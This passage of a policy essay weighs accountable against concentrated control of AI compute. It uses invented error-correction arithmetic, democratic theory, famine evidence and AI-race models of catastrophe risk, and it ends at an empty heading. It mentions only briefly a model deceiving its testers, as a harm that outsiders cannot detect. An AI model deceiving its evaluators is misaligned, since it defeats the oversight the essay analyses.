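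| Detection | 60 days | 10 days |
| Decision | 1 day | 40 days |
| Reversal | 5 days | 10 days |
| Chance of refusal | 30% | 10% |
| Time to replacement | 1,000 days | 500 days |
| Average delay from refusal | 300 days | 50 days |
| **Time to correction** | **366 days** | **110 days** |

The average error is corrected more than three times as fast under B, though decisions take 40 times as long. Almost all of the difference in correction time comes from cases where those in charge refuse to cooperate. In those cases, correction takes 1,066 days under A and 560 under B, compared with 66 and 60 days when they cooperate.

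The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before A became faster.

| Input | Value in the example | A is faster if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of refusal | 30% | below 4.4% |
| A's time to replacement | 1,000 days | below about 147 days |
| B's detection | 10 days | above 266 days |
| B's decision | 40 days | above 296 days |
| B's reversal | 10 days | above 266 days |
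| B's chance of refusal | 10% | above about 61% |
| B's time to replacement | 500 days | above 3,060 days |

Speeding up A's detection, decision and reversal would not be enough to make it faster than B, because refusal alone adds 300 days to A's time. But smaller changes can together reverse the ranking. If A's chance of refusal fell to 10% and B took 100 days to decide, A would need 166 days and B 170. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often people in charge refuse to correct a known error, which is also the hardest input to estimate. If nobody could ever remove them, which would be a form of lock-in, even a small chance of refusal would make the average time infinite.

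#### Harm that finishes first

Neither A nor B would stop a harm that was complete in 20 days. A would not yet have noticed it, and B would have detected it on day 10 but would not decide how to respond until day 50. To act in time, A would have to detect the error within about two weeks, and B would need an emergency power to act before its normal procedure finished.

Reporting deadlines can also be too long for such cases. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which could leave five days to stop a harm that unfolds over 20 days, even if the developer noticed it at once. The deadline is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues for raising the alarm before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm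 is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

Testing a model before release can reveal a dangerous flaw even earlier, before it can do any harm. Friedman noted that accurate forecasts could likewise reveal an economic problem before it arose, though he doubted that economic forecasts were good enough.

#### What the formula leaves out

An average gives every day of error the same weight. If harm grew with the square of how long an error lasts, as it might when a fault spreads, the average error under A would do about ten times as much damage as the average error under B, because A's refusals last so long.

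The formula also leaves out how many errors each arrangement makes. In the example, if B made more than 3.3 times as many errors as A, it would spend more days in error overall. The philosopher Marvin Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) makes a similar objection to David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy who recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people could find and fix quickly and cheaply. Croy argued that monitoring and flexibility cost money and are worth buying only if mistakes are likely to be frequent or severe enough. Developers often can't predict how frequent or severe mistakes will be when a technology is new. Croy's is a good objection to unlimited spending on correctability, but it is weaker where a single error could be catastrophic.

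The formula also counts only real errors. Halting a safe and useful model would itself be an error by the inspector, which someone would then have to correct.

How long a mistake takes to correct depends on the decision as well as on who makes it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that Collingridge thought made technologies slow and expensive to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. A large AI data centre has all of these features, but its operator can stop a training run or move chips to other work much more easily than it can undo the decision to build. An arrangement that is good at correcting how it uses compute could therefore still be bad at correcting how much it builds.

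Historical records do not supply these inputs clearly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission asks for the start, detection and end of an incident in its reporting template but does not define these terms. The end could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, which may be months apart.

### Weights and whose welfare counts

One arrangement can do better on some outcomes and worse on others, so a ranking may depend on how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose Arrangement C scores 90 out of 100 for useful output and 40 for safety, while Arrangement D scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, D wins by 70 to 65. If output gets 70% of the weight, C wins by 75 to 66. The ranking changes when the weight on output passes about 57%, and measuring C and D further can't determine the right weight. Turning incidents into a score out of 100 also requires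 judging how bad they are, so even equal weights are not neutral.

Friedman faced the same difficulty in economics. He named political freedom, efficiency and substantial equality of economic power as basic objectives, and conceded that they were not entirely consistent and might require compromise. Some people would reject any arrangement that made abuse of power likely, however much it produced. Analysts can't settle how much each outcome should count, but they can report each one separately and say which weights would change the result. If one arrangement did better on every measure, the weights would not matter.

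The result also depends on whose welfare counts. A country can become richer or stronger while most of its citizens gain little, so the national interest and the interests of citizens may favour different arrangements. Counting everyone in the world can also change the answer. The American restrictions on chip sales to China might look like a success if only American security counts, but a global assessment would also have to include what Chinese researchers and patients lost.

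Political theorists ask a related question about who should take part in democratic decisions. *Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, divides it into how many members of a political unit should take part, whether some non-members should too, and where the unit's borders should lie. Foreigners usually have no vote on how another country uses its compute. Most AI compute is in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. An American legislature could therefore serve its own voters well but fail most of the people its decisions affect. A multinational consortium would represent more of them, but only those whose governments had joined.

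## The case that accountable control corrects errors better

In the invented example above, outside inspectors and removable managers corrected errors faster than entrenched executives, but only because of the assumption that they would notice more errors and refuse less often to correct them. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have given several reasons to expect real institutions to behave that way. Some of these arguments hold only if voters understand the decision, while for others it is enough that voters can tell something has gone wrong.

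### Removing bad rulers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Political philosophers since Plato had instead asked who should rule.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces Popper's case for democracy to his view of science. He thought all knowledge of society is conjecture, so any policy may fail, and the larger the plan, the more consequences its planners will fail to foresee. He concluded that governments should change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. Rulers whom nobody can remove can ignore bad results and silence the people who report them, so a society needs a way to dismiss its rulers without violence, and the simplest is a majority vote.

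In Popper's account, voters only have to recognise bad government after living under it, and to know whom to blame for it. He didn't assume that the public is well informed, and he rejected the idea that the majority is always right. He preferred two-party systems because they make blame easier to assign, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he overlooked how often rival parties share control of the American government.

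Popper's mechanism affects the part of the delay that comes from a government refusing to correct an error. If a country votes every four years and errors arise evenly between elections, the average wait for the next election is two years. That is longer than the 500 days assumed for the accountable arrangement in the example, though a government that fears defeat may correct the error sooner.

Popper himself raised a serious objection when he restated his theory in *The Economist* in 1988. He conceded that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold accountable (quoted at length in Deeshaa's *Popper and his Theory of Democracy*, 2026). Officials who allocate computing time never stand for election, and neither do the executives of AI companies. Popper's remedy was to balance the power of rulers against other powers. For AI compute, that would mean giving ministers, courts or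 legislators the power to overrule or dismiss the people who make the decisions. The case for accountable control then depends on whether they use that power, which voters can influence only indirectly.

### Knowing where the harm falls

Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can be dismissed for it. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the people who suffer from a mistake are well placed to notice it. He compared them to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. He thought that experts who govern without hearing from the public gradually become a separate class and lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, and that elections help because the debate before a vote brings problems to light.

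The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes the book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann had likened the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who ought to follow the play but can hardly stay awake.

Dewey answered that experts would investigate and publish what they found, and citizens would judge what the findings meant for their common concerns, which takes much less skill than investigating. He added that nobody could know how well the public would judge until open inquiry replaced secrecy and propaganda.

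His answer is convincing for harms that people can feel. A small company knows when the price of renting chips has gone up, and people living beside a data centre know whether its noise keeps them awake. But nobody outside a laboratory notices when a model's weights are stolen or a model deceives its testers, so the public depends on experts to find the problem as well as the remedy.

### Famine as a test

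The economist Amartya Sen (1999) claimed in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, which can be tested against historical records. Rulers do not starve in a famine, so they may have little reason to prevent one if nobody can criticise them or vote them out. Elections give them a reason to act. Newspapers alert the government when people are going hungry, and inform voters if it does nothing.

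Sen also relied on the premise that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort. Most victims are poor people who have lost the means to buy food, and public employment programmes can restore their incomes.

Sen mainly compares India and China. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, four years before India became independent, and the country has had no famine on that scale since. China was in many ways doing better economically, but nearly 30 million people died in its famine of 1958–61, while the government left the policies that caused it uncorrected for three years. Sen blames this on China's lack of opposition parties, a free press or multiparty elections.

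#### Bihar and other disputed cases

The best-known problem for Sen's claim is the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, which *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argued was a counterexample. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) reports that registered deaths exceeded the normal level by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967. In a state of roughly 50 million people, that is 50,000 and 175,000 deaths. Demographers consider these totals unreliable, but registered infant mortality also rose more in the districts where the drought was worst.

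Politics slowed the response. The central government at first refused to accept how severe the crisis was, and considered Bihar's government incompetent even though the same party ran both. An upcoming election gave the state government a reason to hide the problem, and it refused to declare a famine before the vote. It lost, and its successor made the declaration. Bihar eventually received about half the grain it had asked for, most of it American food aid.

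Plümper and Neumayer argue that such delays happen because relief raises taxes or food prices for people who are not hungry. If the victims are few, even an elected government may gain more votes by doing nothing. The researchers predicted that democracies would have some famine deaths but fewer than autocracies, and data from 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000 supported this.

Alex de Waal, a specialist on famine, reached a similar conclusion in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*. He plotted famines in seven countries against a score for freedom of expression that runs from 0 to 1. Except for southern Sudan in 1988, every famine in a country that scored 0.5 or more killed fewer than 100,000 people. De Waal suggests that the exceptions happened where governments were too weak to act or where the victims belonged to minorities with little political weight. Malawi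 may be an example of a weak government. Rubin (2008) found in *The Malawi 2002 Famine* that the country had a free press, pluralist institutions and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames the famine on the government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counted 22 famines. Thirteen struck countries without meaningful elections, eight struck countries with unfree elections, and only one, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, struck an electoral democracy. These figures are limited evidence because they don't show how common each kind of government was. If democracies made up a fifth of the country-years in the study, about four of the famines would be expected to occur in them by chance, but if they made up a twentieth, the expected number would be about one.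 Seventeen of the famines also occurred during conflicts, which can both cause hunger and destroy democracy.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Sen's. Accountable governments seem to prevent the largest famines, but they sometimes neglect smaller ones, especially when the victims have little influence.

They are also worse at correcting harm that never becomes a crisis. India Together, an Indian news site, published an account of how India ended famine but not the endemic hunger that harms hundreds of millions of people, although it had the same elections and newspapers to address both. In AI, a long outage or a fatal malfunction would resemble a famine, while a slow loss of access for university researchers would resemble endemic hunger. AI errors may also lack an easy remedy. A developer can withdraw a model that deceives people, but it may not know how to make the model honest.

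### How the threat of removal changes behaviour

Sen assumed that the fear of losing an election changes what a government does. The economist Robert Barro (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) built models to show when it would. Both models treat the politician as an agent whom voters employ but can't fully observe. Ramos (2023), in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, explains that if the economy stagnates, voters can't easily tell mismanagement from bad luck, and can only keep or replace the politician.

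Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, summarises the solution as leaving politicians just enough benefit from office that they want to keep it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a ruler could take 100 units of benefit in one term by abusing the office, and values each term 80% as much as the one before it. Voters will re-elect any ruler who takes no more than *r* units a term.

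Obeying this rule forever is worth *r* + 0.8*r* + 0.64*r* and so on to the ruler, which adds up to 5*r*. Taking everything at once is worth 100, since the ruler is then dismissed and gets nothing more. The ruler therefore obeys if 5*r* is at least 100 and otherwise takes everything, so voters have to let the ruler take at least 20 units a term.

If voters notice only half of all abuses, a ruler who takes everything has an even chance of staying in office, so abuse is worth 100 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 5*r*), or 100 + 2*r*. Obeying is worth as much only if *r* is at least 33. The next table shows the effects of bad luck and a final term.

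| What voters can see and do | Least they must tolerate, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| They notice every abuse | 20 |
| They notice half of all abuses | 33 |
| They notice half, and also dismiss one well-behaved ruler in ten because of bad luck | 47 |
| The ruler is in a final term | 100 |

Secrecy is valuable to a ruler even when elections are fair. The study notes *Ferejohn (1986)* (2011) point out that in Ferejohn's model, voters would pay for a journalist to reveal the conditions the politician faced, while the politician would pay to keep the journalist quiet.

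In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels dispute that voters can use the threat of voting a government out sensibly, arguing that they punish governments for droughts, floods and other events beyond anyone's control. Their most famous example is the shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they believe cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in the beach counties. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later studied shark attacks throughout the United States and found little evidence that they affected presidential elections.

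The model doesn't require voters to be fair, so it can hold even if Achen and Bartels are right that voters punish rulers for droughts. Such punishment removes more good rulers from office, which weakens the threat of removal, as the third row of the table shows. The threat fails completely only when voters are as likely to keep a ruler who abused power as one who did not.

Politicians who want to be re-elected may also do what looks good instead of what works. An elected official might hesitate to halt a popular model because of a danger that voters can't see, since everyone would notice the disruption but nobody would see the accident that the halt prevented. More public attention would make this worse unless voters also learned why the official had acted.

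### How many people a ruler must satisfy

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. As Plümper and Neumayer summarise it, the theory predicts that leaders who depend on large coalitions will provide more public goods.

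Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion either on a public programme worth $100 to every citizen or on payments to supporters. A coalition of 1,000 people would receive $1 million each, so the leader would pay them instead of funding the programme. A coalition of 50 million would receive only $20 each and would prefer the programme. Supporters are better off with the programme once there are more than 10 million of them, because each payment would then be less than $100.

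Supporters are more loyal when the selectorate, the pool of people from which a leader can draw support, is large relative to the number of supporters needed. If a leader needs 1,000 supporters and could find them among 10 million people, a supporter who helps a challenger has only about one chance in 10,000 of a place in the next coalition. Such supporters put up with serious mistakes. The theory therefore predicts that leaders will refuse correction most often when they depend on a few easily replaced supporters.

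A founder who controls most of a company's votes needs almost no support from other shareholders, although staff and customers can still leave. A national legislature depends on millions of people, but control can pass to far fewer people as it is delegated. Under the Sanders bill, four of the seven commissioners could decide how to vote the public's shares, so a company would only have to satisfy four people. It could do that with favours, which would cost it far less than improving its conduct.

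#### Capture

Such favours are one route to capture. The classic explanations of capture come from two economists. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a rule transferred $1 billion from the American public to five AI companies, each company would gain $200 million and each American would lose about $3. The companies would hire lobbyists, but few citizens would write a letter. George Stigler added in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors.

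Dewey described the problem much earlier, in a passage that emptywheel's *finding the public in a complex society* (2021) quotes. He wrote that corporations try to take hold of the agencies of government more because they are "the most potent and best organized of social forces" than because they plan to.

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that public ownership of compute would move this risk elsewhere rather than remove it. A public computing cooperative frees users from private investors but gives power to whoever writes its allocation rules. National AI programmes tend to favour a few domestic suppliers when they buy equipment. If a cooperative only hands out access to a company's closed models, its managers become the new gatekeepers. Lovén suggests tying the measures together, for example by limiting a cooperative to supporting open-weight models.

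Stigler's point about competitors shows that a captured regulator can be worse than useless, because a company can't normally forbid its rivals to operate, while a regulator working on its behalf can. This weakens one defence of accountable control, that where a company already decides everything, there is no public institution left to capture. A better defence is that legislators can make capture harder by publishing allocation rules, paying independent groups to represent users, and barring officials from taking jobs with the companies they oversee. These measures help most when the organised interests disagree with one another, and large chip owners, developers that rent from them and universities do want different things from a regulator of compute.

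### When majorities get the answer right

The arguments so far rely on voters only to judge results. A more ambitious argument defends democracy on the grounds that "the many" are good at finding correct answers in the first place. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) reviews this school of thought.

The oldest support for this case is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and about 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

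The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single voter when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

Shared errors do almost as much damage. If some of the 101 voters copy the same newspaper, which is itself right 55% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable even though each voter is as reliable as before.

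| Voters who copy the newspaper | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 40 | 55% |

Once 40 people copy the newspaper, their block decides nearly every vote, and the other 61 might as well stay at home.

#### Voter ignorance

Two critics of democracy argue that real voters don't meet Condorcet's conditions. The economist Bryan Caplan contends in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that the public's mistakes about economics are systematic, so they don't cancel out. Because one vote almost never changes a result, people can hold comforting false beliefs about policy without suffering any consequences themselves. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016) and proposes giving better-informed citizens more political power.

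The arithmetic partly supports those who favor small expert groups. A panel of seven people who are each right 70% of the time reaches the right answer by majority vote about 87% of the time, slightly more often than 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. On a technical question, such as whether a safety test measures what it should, a few competent specialists could easily beat a large electorate.

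*Democratic Group Cognition* cites the main replies to the charge that voters are ignorant. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that voters can take cues from people who know more, and Elizabeth Anderson argues that ordinary citizens can judge which experts deserve their trust. These are good replies, but voters who rely on others in this way no longer judge independently, since many will follow the same few sources. Shared sources can still improve the group's judgment. If the newspaper in the example were right 90% of the time, a majority that included 40 of its readers would be right about 90% of the time too. But the group's reliability then depends on those few sources, and for questions about frontier models, the best-informed sources are often the companies whose conduct is in dispute.

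Ignorance also matters less for some questions than for others. Specialists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper services. That second question may have no correct answer, in which case Condorcet's theorem does not apply, but people can object to the risk without understanding the model.

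#### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page offered another reason to trust large groups. In their simulations (2004), computer agents searched a ring of numbers for the highest value, each using its own rule for where to look next. Random teams often did better than teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers used similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. The political theorist Hélène Landemore relied heavily on their work in *Democratic Reason* to argue that democratic procedures are likely to produce better decisions than a council of experts. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) disputes that their work supports this conclusion.

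The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticised the theorem itself, arguing that we can learn nothing from it about diversity in real groups because it follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that whenever one agent gets stuck, another can find an improvement, and that all agents recognise a better answer when they see it. A large enough random team will contain every kind of agent and so can't fail, while the team of "best" agents consists of copies of one agent that sometimes fails.

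Her criticism doesn't refute the more modest claim that people with the same training tend to miss the same things. That is a reason to add outsiders with relevant skills to a safety review, but it doesn't show that an election would do better than the review.

### Who sets the objectives

All these arguments assume that people can agree when something is an error. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) defines an AI system as one that maximises a measurable objective, and argues that the most important disputes over AI are about what that objective should be. A social media feed that promotes angry political posts because they hold people's attention is working correctly towards the objective its owner chose, and users who dislike the result disagree with that choice.

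If Kasy is right, a company could monitor its systems perfectly and never correct the harm, because it wouldn't count the harm as a mistake and so would never detect an error. Correcting the harm would require changing the systems' objective, and Kasy holds that whoever controls the inputs (data, compute, expertise and energy) chooses that objective.

He explains the concentration of those inputs by scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data. One version, from researchers at Google DeepMind, is

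Error = *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28 + *L*₀

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, *A* and *B* are constants, and *L*₀ is error that no amount of scaling can remove. The small exponents make progress expensive. Halving the first term takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the second takes nearly twelve times as much data. Since computation grows roughly with the product of the two, halving both takes about 90 times as much. Few organisations can pay for that, and Kasy says that the race for scale has crowded out non-commercial developers.

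Kasy doubts that markets or individual rights over data would correct the objectives of AI systems. For example, a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from volunteers' records can refuse cover to other people who show the same signs, including those who never shared any data. He also thinks a national ballot every four years is too blunt. He proposes panels of randomly chosen stakeholders, like juries, who would meet regularly, gather information and make decisions. Another option is "liquid democracy", in which people vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust.

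The argument is weakest where it moves from controlling inputs to controlling objectives. A public body that owned a data centre could let its tenants set every objective, as Google does when it rents chips to Anthropic. To give the public a say over objectives, it would have to write conditions into the leases or regulate the developers directly. Owning the compute would then give it leverage, because it could refuse to rent to a developer that broke the conditions.

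In response to concerns about voter ignorance, Kasy argues that the mathematics of AI may be complicated, but the idea that a system maximises a stated objective is simple. A panel could debate whether a feed should maximise the time people spend on it. General-purpose models are harder to assess because developers train them partly to predict text and partly to give answers that human raters approve of. A panel that approved both aims would still need test results to know how the finished model would behave. Randomly chosen members also wouldn't face re-election, so the threat of removal that Barro and Ferejohn studied wouldn't restrain them, though short terms would limit the damage they could do.

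### Whether decisions about compute meet the conditions

Each argument works only under certain conditions, and decisions about compute meet some of them much better than others.

| Argument | What it needs | How well decisions about compute fit |
|---|---|---|
| Popper: removal | Someone identifiable to blame, and the power to dismiss them | Partly. Several companies may share responsibility, and some founders can't be outvoted |
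| Dewey: local knowledge | People who can feel the harm and report it | Well for prices, access and everyday use; badly for stolen weights and hidden flaws |
| Sen: elections and the press | Visible harm, a known remedy, a government able to act, and victims with political weight | Well for outages and fatal accidents at home; badly for slow harm or victims abroad |
| Barro and Ferejohn: the threat of removal | A higher chance of dismissal for abuse than for good conduct | Only if outsiders can see what those in charge did |
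| Bueno de Mesquita: large coalitions | Dependence on many people at every link in the chain | Well for a legislature; badly for a small commission |
| Condorcet: majorities | Voters who are right more often than not and make separate mistakes | Rarely on technical questions |
| Kasy: objectives | Public power over developers' aims, with evidence of how models behave | Possible through leases or regulation, but not through ownership alone |

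The argument that accountable control corrects errors better applies best to price and access. Users know what they pay and how long they wait, a public body can publish both figures, and a bad allocation rule is fairly easy to change. The argument applies least well to safeguards and the decision to stop a training run, because the evidence is technical, a company may keep it secret, and the harm may be irreversible by the time voters hear of it. The case for accountable control is therefore stronger when those in charge refuse to correct a visible error than when only specialists could find the error.

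Some of the secrecy serves a purpose, because publishing how a laboratory protects its weights would help thieves, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability could teach people to use it. Inspectors with security clearance could examine such material and report to a committee of legislators, who could order a halt without publishing the evidence. This would make abuse riskier for the company. But it would also leave the judgement to a few dozen people at most, who would all rely on the same briefings, and the company would find them much easier to win over than an electorate.

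## The case for concentrated control

Defenders of concentrated control argue that a few dozen people can share specialist knowledge, act quickly and keep secrets, and that if they have no competitors, they have nobody to race against. Defenders of private control add that companies already face a check, because dissatisfied customers leave. Several of these arguments are good reasons to limit how many parties control frontier compute, but weaker reasons to let those parties act without anyone who can overrule them.

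### Expertise, scale and speed

Central banks are the usual model for taking technical decisions away from politicians. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government can gain by giving up a power. Unexpected inflation raises employment for a while, so a government that has promised low inflation has a reason to break its promise. Workers and companies foresee this and set higher wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

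Robert Barro and David Gordon turned this into a simple model in 1983. If each point of surprise inflation brings a benefit of *b*, and an inflation rate of π does harm of *a*π²/2, ministers raise inflation until one more point does as much harm as good, which happens at π = *b*/*a*. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that the government would do better to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If ministers would choose 6%, a banker who gives the harm three times the weight would choose 2%. Average employment would be no lower, because people would have expected the 6% and so it would not have created jobs. But employment may swing more after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

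Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. This is only a correlation, and Adam Posen argued that political opposition to inflation, especially from the financial sector, produced both the independence and the low inflation.

Compute could create a similar temptation. A minister facing an election might press a public laboratory to release a popular model before finishing its safety tests, while a board with long, fixed terms could hold to the tests it had announced. But legislatures usually set central bankers' goal, question them in public, and can change the law that makes them independent. Statistical offices publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when the bank is failing to control it. By Bovens's definition, this oversight counts as accountability, though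 the sanction is slow. The head of a private AI company is also free from elections, but has neither the public mandate nor the hearings, and no monthly index shows how safe the company's models are.

Concentration could also speed up research by pooling chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so three equal laboratories that merged would advance about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. Gan assumed the square-root relationship and did not measure it.

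Small groups can usually decide faster too, but public bodies can move quickly if they prepare. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning doesn't guarantee a fast decision, but an accountable arrangement need not take the 40 days it took in the earlier example.

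### Why rivals cut corners

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of rival companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) observes that each company may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. If this competition causes the danger, reducing the number of competitors should reduce the danger.

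The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It works as follows.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
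4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also costs it ε/*n*, because it would have won one race in *n* anyway and would now win with a more dangerous system. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

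*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

The result depends on what the teams know and on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

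| What each team knows | Importance of skill (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |

Adding more teams usually makes the outcome worse. The exception is the fifth row, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

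The table also shows that teams behave most safely when they know nothing about capabilities, which counts against disclosure. But these teams choose once and can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. If the risk of a shared disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Hidden capabilities then do harm, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Real developers watch and respond to each other, so the second model seems a better guide to disclosure.

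#### Fewer laboratories or a common rule

Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. If a binding rule fixes the share of computing power each of three laboratories may use to make models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

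The reason lies in how much each laboratory demands in return for waiting. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the share of the prize at stake (half). Three laboratories each demand a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points, and two demand about 4.3. A single laboratory would demand 0.25, which is also the figure under the common rule. In this model, then, a monopoly and a binding rule slow development equally.

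A regulator that answered to the public could do better than the monopoly, because it would have a reason to consider the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry. The laboratories in Gan's model care only about their own stakes, so neither the single laboratory's decisions nor the common rule that suits the industry reflects that harm.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it substantially, to 3.8%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. It lists consolidation as one of several possible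 remedies, along with regulating resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor.

Voluntary promises reduce the risk much less. If only one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan estimates that if every laboratory raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall only to 54%, partly because the laboratories would also race harder.

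There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one, but increased their own risk of a setback. Contrary to the registered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a player's attitude to risk made a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so and, in some versions of the game, when they were behind. This fits the idea that rivals provoke each other, but every game had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding more.

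Merging laboratories within one country also leaves foreign rivals in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists assumptions that an American racing strategy requires, including that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and that another country is racing or soon will be. Someone who accepts those assumptions may want a single national project because it would go faster, but Gan argues for fewer laboratories because they would go slower, and the same merger can't be relied on to do both.

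### The unilateralist's curse

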